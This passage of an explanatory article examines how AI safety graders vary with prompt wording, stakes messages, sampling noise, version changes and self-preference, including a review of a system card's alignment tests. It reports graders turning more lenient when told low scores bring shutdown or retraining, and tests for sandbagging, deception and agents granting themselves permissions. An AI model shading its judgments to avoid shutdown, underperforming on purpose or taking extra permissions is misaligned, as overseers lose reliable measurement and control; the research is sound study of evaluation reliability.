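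Two design choices each moved the average rate by only about two or three points, though Zhang had expected them to matter: whether the grader assesses a response claim by claim or as a whole, and whether the instructions cast it as an expert. Rewording the instructions within a single design moved a model's rate by up to 10.8 points on average. One of the three phrasings was nearly always the strictest. Among other differences, it called the grader a "seasoned content safety specialist" where another said "senior AI safety evaluator", a detail few developers would think to report.

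Copyright requests, which make up a quarter of the total, accounted for most of the change. Their harmful rate changed by 39.6 points, probably because it is debatable whether a paraphrase of a protected text counts as harm. No other category changed by more than 5.4 points, and the chemical and biological requests changed by 4.3. Results on a benchmark without copyright requests would probably vary much less between graders.

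Some verdicts change even when a grader reads the same prompt twice, so a fair test of wording has to subtract that noise. Weng, Feng and Xie did this in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), using records of AI agents' actions. They reworded a safety policy, and three annotators unanimously agreed that the rewrites preserved its meaning. After subtracting the noise, the most disruptive rewrite, which gathered the policy's exceptions at the front, flipped 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts, 6.6% of Gemini 3 Flash's and 6.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. GPT-5.6 Sol, the study's one large grader and the monitor in OpenAI's monitorability tests, showed no flips beyond the noise.

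Weng and colleagues also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one. This changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, all but one of them from unsafe to safe. In their own figures, real changes had several times the effect of cosmetic ones, although they argue that graders respond to both with "comparable strength". The graders followed the policy but were also somewhat sensitive to its layout, which matters when two target models have similar results.

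The length of the policy matters as well. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, November 2026) describes a problem it calls multi-rule inconsistency. In one case, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old. The target model says that it generally is and suggests trying it for a few weeks, without encouraging the parent to consult a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 checked this response against a single rule, which forbids regulated advice, and found a violation. It then checked the same response against 57 rules from OpenAI's published guidelines, including that one, and found no violations.

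The two verdicts contradict each other, because a response that breaks one rule in a list can't comply with the whole list. In another case, the target model tells someone who feels "a bit buzzed" to take over from a drunker driver. GPT-OSS-120B found a violation when it checked only the rule against encouraging illicit behavior, and none when it checked all 57. Liao and colleagues at Princeton University found that inconsistent graders were almost always more lenient when the list was longer. The inconsistency grew with the length of the list in every model they tested. Prompting graders to reason in a structured way didn't reliably help, but further training and clearer rules did.

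Checking one rule at a time may not always be best, because false positives can add up. If a grader wrongly flagged 1% of harmless responses under each rule, and the errors were independent, 57 separate checks would flag 44% of harmless responses at least once. With the same grader and policy, a developer could therefore get a low violation rate by putting all the rules in one long prompt and a high one by putting each rule in its own short prompt.

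### Telling the grader what is at stake

A grader's instructions sometimes include the evaluation's purpose. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this makes graders lenient. Three open models each graded the same 1,520 responses under four conditions. One condition gave no purpose, and the other three told the grader either that low scores would lead to retraining, that low scores would lead to permanent shutdown, or that high scores would lead to release to millions of users.

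The largest drop in unsafe ratings on the two safety benchmarks came from a version of DeepSeek-R1. A message about the release lowered the share of borderline HarmBench responses it marked unsafe from 33.1% to 23.3%. But the same message made it 2.4 points stricter on borderline responses from the other benchmark, WildGuard.

The average effect was small. The paper's text gives a range of 2.2 to 3.5 points, depending on the grader and the message, but its full tables for the two benchmarks give averages of 0.3 to 2.6 points. Of the 72 combinations of grader, message, benchmark and type of response, 46 became more lenient, 16 became stricter and 10 didn't change. The graders do seem to lean slightly towards leniency, though the stakes may not be the whole cause. The baseline prompt had no extra text, and extra text alone can change verdicts. When Weng and colleagues added version numbers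 and committee notes to a policy, between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts flipped, mostly towards unsafe.

Reading the grader's reasoning would not have exposed the effect. Gupta and colleagues searched DeepSeek-R1's reasoning in 4,560 judgments for keywords about the consequences and found none.

### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same verdict

At temperature zero, a language model always picks the next word it scores highest, so the same prompt should always produce the same verdict. Tamba (2026) tested this in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, using safety-evaluation software from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The software set no temperature for its grader, so the provider's default of 1.0 applied, and some borderline items split almost evenly between pass and fail over 20 runs. At temperature zero, the verdict still changed between runs for one or two of seven borderline items.

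The likely reason is that the scores themselves vary slightly. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the last digits. In standard arithmetic on most computers, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the sixteenth decimal place. Providers process many customers' requests together, and the mix of requests can change which routines run and the order in which they add. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant partly attribute the flips they saw to this. *Pinned and Still Unstable* suggests that the variation could also come from differences in hardware, or from models that send each request through only some of their parts, with the route depending on what else is being processed. It did not isolate any of these causes.

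Such tiny differences can change the verdict when UNSAFE and SAFE have nearly equal scores, but not when UNSAFE scores far higher. If a grader writes out its reasoning first, one changed word early on can lead to a different conclusion.

Some graders are much more consistent than others. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), setting the temperature to zero cut GPT-4o-mini's flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8%, but GPT-4.1-mini's only from 13.9% to 7.9%. *Pinned and Still Unstable* ran its graders ten times on general chat and found that Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 0.13% of its verdicts on one benchmark, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 flipped between 5% and 10%. Tamba reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer offer a temperature setting.

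In a large sample, random changes in a grader's verdicts mostly cancel out. GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its votes between Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's runs, but the win rates changed by only half a point. Random changes matter more when a result depends on a few verdicts, like the 34 serious flags in OpenAI's simulated coding work. Developers can reduce this noise by rerunning the grader and averaging the results, but this doesn't correct a grader that is consistently too strict.

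### Which comparisons survive a change of grader

If a new grader is stricter with every model to the same degree, all the violation rates rise but the models' ranking stays the same. The ranking can change if a new grader or rubric is stricter with some models' responses than with others', and a small gap between two models is easier to reverse than a large one.

In Zhang's results, DeepSeek V3 had the highest harmful rate under all 12 sets of instructions, and MiniMax M2 had the lowest or tied for it, but the order in between changed. GLM-5 had a higher harmful rate than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was also the grader, under nine sets, the same rate under one and a lower rate under two. Zhang also tried three different graders, but used GLM-5 as a grader only with the strictest phrasing, so the higher rates it produced can't be attributed to the change of grader alone.

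Comparisons of one model under two conditions can depend less on the choice of grader. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of safeguards, used four graders to score the same stored responses from two test conditions. All four found that the same condition let more attacks through. Their success rates differed because some graders counted code with the working structure of an attack but none of the harmful content as a successful attack, and others didn't.

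A noisy grader can also pick up clear differences between responses. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a grader scored 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The typical spread between repeated scores grew from 0.07 to 1.01 as the temperature rose, but the correlation between the average scores and the intended level of sycophancy stayed at about 0.88. The responses came from three widely separated levels, which made them easy to rank.

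Rerunning one grader is a weak test of whether a ranking will hold with a different grader. *Pinned and Still Unstable* examined 15 comparisons between chat models, each with a winner its author expected in advance. The expected model won 12 of them in every rerun of the main grader, but only eight with every grader. The graders chose the better answer, not the safer one, so the proportions may differ for safety.

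A different grader is most likely to change results that depend on a fixed limit. With a limit of 20%, DeepSeek V3 would have passed under some of Zhang's grading instructions and failed under others, even though its responses were the same. AILuminate's top grade has this weakness because it uses a fixed limit of 0.1%. Its other grades compare a system with a reference, so if the same graders score both, some of the effect of their strictness cancels out.

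## Does a grader keep the same standard over time?

Rater drift is a change over time in how a rater applies the same standard. A teacher marking a large pile of essays may be harsher by the end than at the start, and clinical trials recheck their human raters for this reason. A language model whose weights stay fixed doesn't tire, and it usually grades each response without seeing the previous ones. But its verdicts can still change if someone changes the rubric, the settings or the parser, or replaces the model.

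Replacing the grading model can change scores substantially. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had language models grade 977 Portuguese school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Switching from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 raised the average score by 45 points, and then switching to Sonnet 4.6 lowered it by 133, although the essays and instructions were the same.

Sometimes the provider replaces the grader without the user doing anything, because some model names are aliases that can be redirected to a newer model. A dated snapshot, such as gpt-5.4-mini-2026-03-17, is safer because the name should always refer to one release. According to *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026), a study of graders for database queries, OpenAI offered dated snapshots to its API users in April and May 2026, but Anthropic and Google did not.

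Edits to the grading criteria can matter as much as a new model. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) examines τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents. One release of the benchmark changed the criteria for 14 of its 50 airline tasks. The release notes listed the fixes, with no warning that old and new scores were no longer comparable. Regrading 800 old runs under the new criteria changed 77 results, some from pass to fail and some the other way. GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places in the ranking.

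### How a new grader can look like a safety gain

Suppose a developer tests each release with 1,000 prompts, and the old model gives 100 unsafe responses. The old grader catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 18 of the 900 safe ones (2%), so the developer publishes a violation rate of 10.8%. Before the next release, the developer switches to a more lenient grader, which catches only 70% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. The new model gives 120 unsafe responses. The new grader flags 84 of these and about 9 of the 880 safe ones, so the published rate falls to 9.3% even though the new model is worse.

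| | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| Old model's responses | **10.8%** (published) | 7.9% |
| New model's responses | 12.6% | **9.3%** (published) |

The published rate fell from 10.8% to 9.3%, but it would have risen if either grader had scored both models. If the two models had been equally safe, the published rate would have fallen further, to 7.9%.

The developer might have changed graders without meaning to hide anything, because the new one was cheaper or the old one was no longer available. Readers who see a general warning that graders change between reports, like the one in OpenAI's report on Astra, know not to compare the two figures, but they don't know what the comparison would have shown. The developer could show them by also reporting either the 7.9% or the 12.6%.

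### Three ways a new version can differ

The new grader in this example is simply more lenient. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, describe two other kinds of change, which are harder to repair. They write the score that version *v* of a grader gives to an item *x* as

$$s_v(x) = g_v\left(w_v^\top z(x) + b_v\right)$$

Here *z(x)* is a list of assessments of the item on separate criteria. The weights *w* set how much each criterion counts, and the offset *b* is added to every item's total. The function *g* turns the total into the score the grader outputs, and a higher total gives a higher score. A new version of the grader can change *w*, *b* or *g*.

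| Failure | What changes | What the scores look like | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved origin | The offset *b* | Scores rise or fall, but items keep their order | Calibrate: convert old scores to the new scale |
| Changed order | The weights *w* | Some pairs of items swap places | Rescore the old items with the new version |
| Lost resolution | The function *g* flattens | Most items get the same score | Don't use the new version |

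In a safety test, a moved origin could mean that a new grader rates every response as slightly more harmful than the old grader did. The order could change if a new version gives less weight to an opening apology, so that the biscuit tin response now ranks as worse than a blunt but vague one. No conversion formula can correct for a changed order, because two responses with the same old score can have different new scores, and a formula that uses only the old score would give both the same result.

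Zhang and Yang tested three pairs of downloadable models, whose weights they could freeze. The models graded research proposals based on submissions to machine learning conferences, not safety outputs, so the sizes of the shifts can't be carried over to safety evaluations. Each model graded a fixed set of 48 anchor proposals, including 12 sound and 12 flawed ones, and a wider pool of at least 220.

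The table gives shifts in standard deviations. Rank agreement is Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two sets of scores put the proposals in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. The last column compares two runs of the same version, because some reordering is noise.

| Pair | Shift on anchors | Shift on wider pool | Rank agreement, old with new | Rank agreement, old with itself / new with itself |
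|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 0.61 | 0.70 / 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 0.51 | 0.70 / 0.82 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 0.18 | 0.34 / 0.76 |

Qwen comes closest to a moved origin. The new version was more lenient with weak, middling and strong proposals alike.

Gemma's average score shifted little between versions, but the order of the proposals changed. Gemma 4 was much stricter than Gemma 3 on the proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest (by 0.80 standard deviations) and more lenient on those they had rated highest (by 0.43), and these changes mostly cancel out in the average. Calibration made predictions of the new scores worse here. Using the old scores unchanged gave an average error of 1.01 points, while converting them with a formula fitted on anchors gave an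 average error of 1.20.

Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals in the wider pool the same score. Every reply was readable and each proposal got a different justification, so the software had not failed. When Zhang and Yang asked the model only to list defects, it listed more for the flawed anchors than for the sound ones. The problem arose when it had to turn its assessment into a number. Rewording the prompt restored some of the variation in scores, and the model did not have this problem when grading computer code. A developer who read a few of the justifications would probably have concluded that the grader was working.

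The paper's best-known result for this pair is that 59% of the top 30% of proposals changed when Mistral Small 3.2 replaced 3.1, but an analysis in its appendix implies about 34%. When most proposals have the same score, which of them make the top 30% depends largely on how the software breaks ties.

Zhang and Yang also tested whether the newer versions differed because they knew more about the research topics. They gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same facts about each proposal, which barely narrowed the gap between versions. But the test was limited, because the facts touched on only about 5% of the flaws that human reviewers had found.

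### A check before switching graders

For anyone about to switch graders, Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls on anchors that include known good and known bad items. The developer asks three questions in order:

1. Has the new version lost resolution? It has if more than half of its scores fall on one value, or if it barely separates the good anchors from the bad ones. The developer should then keep the old grader.
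2. Has the order changed? It has if the two versions agree with each other less than either agrees with itself. The developer should then rescore the old items or keep the old grader.
3. Do more than 10% of pass/fail decisions change? If so, the developer should calibrate.

Zhang and Yang settled on these thresholds after seeing much of their data. They then tried the first and third checks on two new pairs of commercial models. Neither pair had lost resolution, and both needed calibration.

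The second check is less settled. By that rule, Qwen's order changed too, since the two versions' agreement of 0.61 is below both 0.70 and 0.68. Zhang and Yang still call Qwen "predominantly an origin change". OpenAI's new pair, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, would also fail the second check on the anchors. Perhaps few real replacements are pure changes of origin. If so, developers should expect to rescore more often than calibrate.

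The audit also measured the size of shifts poorly. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors but 0.73 stricter on the wider pool, and 12.5% of accept/reject decisions changed on the anchors, compared with 33% on the pool. For Gemma, the anchors overstated the shift. A small anchor set can show that the scale has moved, but correcting a published rate requires a sample that resembles the outputs used to calculate it.

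### Are newer graders stricter?

Zhang and Yang found no consistent direction in how graders' strictness changed. Qwen became more lenient and GPT became stricter. DeepSeek's larger V4 model was more lenient than the smaller one. In Sunkavalli's five comparisons, two newer graders were more lenient and three were stricter.

*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) also found large shifts towards strictness. In the study, 20 commercial models reviewed papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, in November 2026. On 183 randomly chosen papers, Claude Opus 4.6 would have accepted 62% and Opus 5.5 would have accepted 10%. On 60 papers, Gemini 3.8 Flash would have accepted 68% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen 15%. No paper moved from reject to accept in either comparison. Telling the models that the conference accepts about 30% of submissions didn't remove the difference. On a smaller set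 of papers, Opus 4.6 then accepted 92% and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%.

These swings are so large partly because of the scale. Reviewers rate papers from 1 to 4, with 3 and 4 counting as acceptance, and the models gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews, so a slightly harsher model can turn many 3s into 2s. The models' rankings were more stable. On 57 papers, the two Opus versions' rankings had a correlation of 0.73, although their acceptance rates differed by 44 percentage points. A safety verdict also has a cutoff between safe and unsafe, so violation rates could swing in the same way if many responses are borderline, but should swing much less if most are plain refusals.

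To find the source of the change, Guo separated the two stages of a review, writing a critique and turning it into a rating. Guo removed the ratings and recommendations from both Opus versions' reviews of 79 papers and had each version rate both sets of critiques. Replacing Opus 4.6's critiques with Opus 5.5's lowered the acceptance rate by an average of 35 percentage points, compared with a total gap of 51 points. Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, and Opus 4.6 listed 12. Another model checked these weaknesses against the papers and found support for 83% of Opus 5.5's and 87% of Opus 4.6's.

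If the violation rate rises after a change of grader, the new grader may be catching violations that the old one missed. In that case, the earlier rate was too low, and going back to the old grader would make it too low again.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found much smaller differences between versions. It measured how often graders matched human labels on four datasets, three of which asked graders to pick the better of two responses. Between neighbouring releases of MiniMax's M2 series, accuracy on those three datasets changed by at most 2.2 percentage points, and no change was statistically significant. Among four sizes of Qwen3, only the step from the smallest model to the next reliably improved accuracy. On one dataset, that step raised accuracy from 46%, which is worse than guessing, to 62%.

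This is consistent with Guo, because a grader that becomes harsher on both responses will usually still pick the same winner. Pairwise tests can therefore miss a shift in strictness that would substantially change a violation rate.

Yang and colleagues call the underlying problem "evaluator-replacement ambiguity". When a score changes along with the grader, the cause could be better judgment, a different bias or a different parser. The parser caused trouble in one of their own experiments, where pairs of graders debated before giving a final verdict. Accuracy rose by up to 32 points, but the software had recorded every unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A and had not saved the raw replies. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

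### Telling a changed grader from a changed model

Companies that monitor their products face the same ambiguity. If a model grades a chatbot's responses every day and the average score falls, either the chatbot has become worse or the grader has become stricter. Yitao Li's *Who Drifted* (2026) distinguishes the two cases with anchors that people labeled in advance.

The grader scores the chatbot's new responses and, after every few, rescores one anchor. The anchors and their human labels never change, even when the chatbot does. If the gap between the grader's anchor scores and the human labels shifts, the grader must have changed.

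Random variation also moves the gap a little, so the method needs a rule for when to raise an alarm. Li's rule works like a series of bets. To test whether the grader has become stricter, the software starts with a wealth of 1 and updates it after each anchor:

$$W_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\left[1 + \lambda_i\,(\bar{q} - g_i)\right]$$

Here *g* is the gap between the grader's score and the human label on that anchor, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and *q̄* is the average gap at the start. The size of each bet, *λ*, depends only on earlier anchors. If the grader has not changed, the bets are fair and the expected wealth stays at 1, so the chance that the wealth ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. If the grader has become stricter, the gaps tend to fall below *q̄* and the wealth grows. Li ran ten series of bets, one in each direction for each of five quality scores, which keeps the total chance of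 a false alarm at or below 10%, however long the monitoring lasts. In Li's simulations, the common alternative of running an ordinary 5% significance test after every new score raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

A second alarm monitors the chatbot's own scores for a fall. If only this alarm goes off, the method attributes the change to the chatbot. If the anchor alarm goes off first, or within a set number of responses after the second alarm, the method attributes the change to the grader. This grace period is necessary because a stricter grader also lowers the chatbot's scores, which may set off the second alarm before enough anchors have been rescored.

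Li tested the method on general assistant responses and on summaries, using simulated streams with two real changes of grader. The first was a stricter scoring prompt. With 200 anchors, one rescored after every five responses, and a grace period of 300 responses, the method correctly attributed the change to the grader in 110 of 120 runs on assistant responses and in all 120 on summaries. The method can fail with too few anchors. With 50 anchors, one rescored after every 20 responses, and a shorter grace period, it wrongly attributed 48 of 60 simulated grader changes to the chatbot.

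The other change, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to the more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash, is closer to a false safety gain. The method detected it in all 60 runs on assistant responses and in 50 of 60 on summaries. It never attributed the change to the chatbot, but that was partly guaranteed, because a lenient grader raises scores and the second alarm only responds to a fall. A safety team that watches only for rising violation rates would likewise miss a switch to a more lenient grader, which only the anchors would reveal.

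When the grader and the chatbot change together, the method attributes the change to the grader. This result doesn't rule out a change in the chatbot, so nobody should rely on the chatbot's scores until someone has recalibrated the grader.

### What pinning, rescoring and anchors can repair

Version pinning means using the same dated snapshot, or the same downloaded weights, for every test. Pinning would prevent the false gain in the worked example, because the developer would compare 10.8% with 12.6%. It doesn't remove the noise between runs that *Pinned and Still Unstable* measured. A provider can also change how it runs a snapshot, so downloaded weights offer a stronger guarantee.

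A more serious limit of pinning is that a frozen grader can make different mistakes on a new model's outputs. Jiapeng Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, tested this on 35 AI coding agents that had tried to fix the same 250 software bugs. Three graders judged whether each fix worked, and Li checked their verdicts against the software's own tests. All three graders were more likely to accept a failed fix if it came from a stronger agent. One of them, GPT-6 Sol, accepted between 2% and 69% of an agent's failed fixes, depending on the agent. In one case, a new configuration of an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 0.4 percentage points fewer bugs than the old one, but two graders scored it 8.0 and 9.6 points higher.

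These were coding tasks, and software tests are imperfect labels. But something similar could happen in safety evaluations if newer models' violations are harder to spot, as they might be when a model's written reasoning gets shorter. The violation rate measured by a pinned grader would then fall even if the true rate had not changed. Anchors would not reveal the problem, because they contain only old outputs. Correcting the new agent's score using the grader's error rates on the old agent raised the average error in a comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Jiapeng Li recommends having people label a sample of current outputs from both versions instead.

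Rescoring means running the new grader on the old model's stored responses, which is how the worked example gets its 7.9%. Because rescoring needs no conversion formula, it works whether the new grader ranks responses differently or only shifts the scale's origin. The new grader must still be accurate on older responses, and *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) is somewhat reassuring on this point. Graders trained on stronger models' responses judged weaker models' responses about as well as graders trained on the weaker models' responses did, though less accurately than they judged the kind of responses they were trained on.

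Rescoring is only possible if the developer has kept the responses. *Rewarding Success as Risk* (2026), an audit of a robot safety leaderboard, recommends logs detailed enough to rescore every run without repeating it, and a card that records the exact version of the grading code. Rescoring can also introduce errors. When the τ²-bench researchers replayed old runs, the software rebuilt the simulated environment without the customer's tools, so each replayed customer action failed. The new version of the software printed a warning and continued grading as if the customer had done nothing.

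Rescoring an anchor set takes less work than rescoring everything, and it shows how far the scale has moved. In Sunkavalli's essay data, a school that switched graders from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have seen its students' average fall by 133 points with no change in their writing. Calibrating each version on 100 human-scored essays reduced this false decline to 0.1 points on average. Rescoring 20 essays would usually have detected four of the five version changes, but detecting the smallest, a 19-point shift, would have taken about 100.

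A safety test would probably need more anchors than this, because a safe/unsafe verdict carries less information than a score out of 1,000. With 12 unsafe responses among the anchors, the old grader in the worked example would catch about 11 and the new one about 8, a difference that could easily be chance. With 200, they would be expected to catch 180 and 140, and chance is unlikely to explain that gap. The anchors also need replacing from time to time. If the developer changes its policy on what counts as unsafe, the old human labels no longer represent the standard, and a grader that follows the new policy correctly will appear to have drifted.

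Pinning a commercial model works only as long as the provider offers it. Partway through Sunkavalli's study, the provider classed Sonnet 4 as a legacy model and cut off access. Sunkavalli had graded the Portuguese essays but had not begun the English ones, so there are no English results for that version. Several older chat benchmarks face the same problem because they specify a version of GPT-4 as their grader. *JudgeArena* (2026), a tool that reruns such benchmarks with a grader of the user's choice and its own scoring method, warns that its scores aren't directly comparable with the published ones.

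A developer who knows that a grader will soon be retired can run the old and new graders on both models' responses, which fills in all four cells of the table. After the retirement, the developer can no longer get the 12.6%, but can still get the 7.9% by rescoring the old responses with the new grader. If the developer didn't keep those responses, they can use stored anchor scores to estimate how the standard changed. Without the responses or the anchor scores, nobody can tell whether the fall from 10.8% to 9.3% came from the model or the grader.

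## Do graders share the errors of the models they grade?

Developers often grade a new model with one of their older ones. The two models may have similar training data, writing styles and gaps in judgment, so the older model may grade the new one too leniently. Suppose the developer in the biscuit tin example grades its new chatbot with last year's version, and the grader marks the paperclip response as safe. This could happen for at least four reasons.

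A grader may prefer text that resembles its own writing, which researchers call self-preference. A common explanation, given in Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), is that models tend to grade text more generously when they assign it a high probability, and they assign a high probability to their own writing.

The grader may also score the same text more leniently when its prompt names the company's own chatbot as the source than when it names a competitor's.

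Preference leakage works through training data. Developers often train models on text that other models generated. If the grader generated the chatbot's training text, the chatbot may have picked up the grader's style, and the grader may then reward that style. According to Tech Times, this can also happen if the text came from an ancestor or descendant of the grader, or from another model in the same family.

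Finally, the two models may have the same blind spot. If neither treats advice about opening one's own tin as risky, the chatbot will give the advice and the grader will pass it. This can happen without favoritism, because the grader would pass the same advice from any company's chatbot.

| Cause | A test that would detect it | What the test requires |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for its own text | Have several models grade each other's responses, and see whether each is unusually lenient with its own | Responses and verdicts from several models |
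| Favor towards a name | Show the grader the same text under different developers' names | One set of responses |
| Preference leakage | Train copies of one model on text from different generators, and see whether each generator favors the copy trained on its text | Control over the training data |
| Shared blind spot | Compare the grader's verdicts with reference labels, item by item | Labels from people |

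A grader could show no favoritism and still pass the paperclip response. Only reference labels can expose a blind spot, because the other tests compare verdicts with each other rather than with the right answer. Preference leakage is the hardest of the four for outsiders to check, since most developers don't disclose where their training text came from.

### Do models prefer their own text?

A model that picks its own response over another model's may simply have written the better one. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to rule this out by comparing responses of about equal quality. They had 20 models answer 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which weren't among the 20, scored every response from 0 to 10, and the researchers kept only the pairs whose scores differed by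 at most 0.25.

Each model then chose between its own response and an equally good one from another model. It made each choice twice, with the order swapped, and the researchers counted a preference only if it picked its own response both times. Some models tend to pick whichever response comes first, so they rarely choose the same one twice. To allow for this, the researchers subtracted a baseline:

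$$\beta = \rho - \rho_{\text{null}}$$

Here *ρ* is the rate at which the model picked its own response both times. The baseline, *ρ*<sub>null</sub>, is the rate at which it picked a designated response both times when other models had written both responses. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the strongest self-preference, with a rate of 74% against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the weakest, with 19% against 42%, so it tended to choose other models' responses over its own.

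Of the 20 models, eight significantly favored their own responses, nine significantly favored other models' responses, and three showed no clear bias. The average bias was close to zero. A developer can't correct for self-preference by subtracting a standard amount, because even the direction of the bias depends on the grader.

Jinming Yang and colleagues found no clear relationship between the quality of a model's responses and its bias, although they write in their introduction that stronger models often have larger self-preference, and Tech Times repeats the idea. Their results do show that a capable model can be strongly biased in either direction. The scores of the four weakest of the 20 graders mean little, because those graders did barely better than guessing even when one response was clearly better. The breakdown by type of request is also unreliable, since two tables in the paper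 give different figures for the same models.

The researchers intend the baseline to cancel out general style preferences, such as a preference for long answers, but it removes less than they suggest. It averages over pairs in which each response takes a turn as the designated one, so a preference for long answers helps the designated response about as often as it hurts it. A grader that prefers long answers and also writes them would still appear to favor itself. One could distinguish this from actual self-preference only by checking whether other graders prefer the same responses just as much.

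The study also tested a remedy on four models with strong self-preference. The graders compared the responses separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity instead of giving one overall verdict, and the response that won on most criteria won overall. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average, with a 70% drop for LongCat and an average drop of about 19% for the other three models. Asking the graders to explain their reasoning before judging sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

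### Grading a competitor's responses and one's own

In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026), a physician, took 50 health conversations and deleted the second half of the user's last message. A safe response would notice that something was missing and ask about it, or at least express uncertainty, rather than answer confidently. Afrasyab had models from four developers grade the same responses, which makes it possible to separate favoritism from general leniency.

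Four models responded to all 50 conversations, and each then graded all 200 responses. The table shows the share of each model's responses that each grader marked as appropriate, with the models' grades for their own responses in bold.

| Model that responded | Graded by GPT-5.5 | Graded by Claude Opus 4.8 | Graded by Grok 4.3 | Graded by Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94% | **94%** | 90% | 92% |
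| GPT-5.5 | **86%** | 78% | 67% | 64% |
| Grok 4.3 | 84% | 78% | **74%** | 74% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% | 72% | 56% | **72%** |

GPT-5.5 approved 86% of its own responses, while the other graders approved an average of 70% of them. Part of this 16-point gap reflects general leniency, because GPT-5.5 also approved 83% of the other three models' responses, compared with an average of 78% from the other graders of those responses, and was the most lenient grader overall. Subtracting this 5-point difference leaves an apparent bonus of 11 points for its own work. The same calculation gives a bonus of 11 points for Gemini, 4 points for Grok, and −2 points for Opus.

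Across all four models, Afrasyab found a positive association between sharing a provider with the grader and getting a better grade. A permutation test compared the real pairing of graders and models with the other 23 possible pairings. The real pairing gave the largest effect, so the p-value is 1/24, or about 0.04. That is the lowest p-value this test could produce, but it is still modest evidence. The result for GPT-5.5 alone wasn't statistically significant.

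Even so, the choice of grader affected the ranking. With GPT-5.5 as the only grader, GPT-5.5 was rated overconfident in 14% of cases and came second, one response ahead of Grok at 16%. When only the other developers' models graded each system, GPT-5.5's rate rose to 30% and Grok's to 21%. These rates aren't directly comparable, because each system had a different set of three graders. A fairer check is to use the same panel for every system and drop one grader at a time. GPT-5.5 came third every time.

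The study can't show why the bonus arose. It included one model from each developer, and each model served as both grader and target, so a preference for a model's own text would look the same as a preference for its developer's style. Leakage through training data could also have contributed.

### The Claude Opus 4.8 report

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 discusses the problem of related graders. Claude models graded several tests in the alignment assessment, which looks for behavior such as deception and sabotage. For example, Claude Mythos Preview graded 780 transcripts for signs that Opus 4.8 had deliberately underperformed or refused. A researcher read the five transcripts with the most suspicious scores and found no clear case of deliberate underperformance. Anthropic doesn't mention anyone checking the other 775 for missed signs.

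Another test measured how well Opus 4.8 follows Claude's constitution, which sets out the values and behavior Anthropic wants. An investigator model played out about 1,000 scenarios with Opus 4.8. Opus 4.7, its immediate predecessor, then scored each transcript from −3 to +3 on 15 dimensions, including honesty and harm avoidance. On all 15, Opus 4.8's score was the best of the four Claude models tested or statistically equivalent to the best.

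Anthropic acknowledges that these scores may inherit Opus 4.7's biases. It also warns that a model that reasons like its grader may score well for reasons unrelated to the constitution. But it doesn't think inherited bias explains much of Opus 4.8's strong scores, and it cites a test of self-preference in support.

In that test, the graders scored the safety of an AI agent's actions from 0 to 10. Some of the transcripts included unacceptable behavior, such as an agent giving itself extra permissions. The prompt attributed the transcript either to Claude or to another developer's model, and Anthropic measured how much the name changed the score. It ran four versions, which varied whether the grader was told it was Claude and whether it could reason before scoring. Opus 4.8 showed no measurable bias in any of them. Opus 4.7 showed a small but statistically significant bias of up to 0.4 points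 towards transcripts labeled as Claude's.

Opus 4.8 therefore passed the test, but Opus 4.7 graded the constitution scenarios. The 0.4 points probably don't matter much here, because all four models compared were Claude models. A bonus for the name should have raised all their scores, so it couldn't easily have put Opus 4.8 ahead.

More seriously, changing the label can't reveal errors of reasoning that the grader shares with the target model. The grader reads the same transcript under both names, so if it overlooks a subtle deception when the transcript is labeled Claude, it will also overlook it under another label, and the measured bias will be zero. Anthropic also had a smaller model write all the transcripts so that graders couldn't recognize their own work. This isolates the effect of the name, as Anthropic intended, but the test therefore provides no evidence about graders' preference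 for their own text, preference leakage or shared blind spots.

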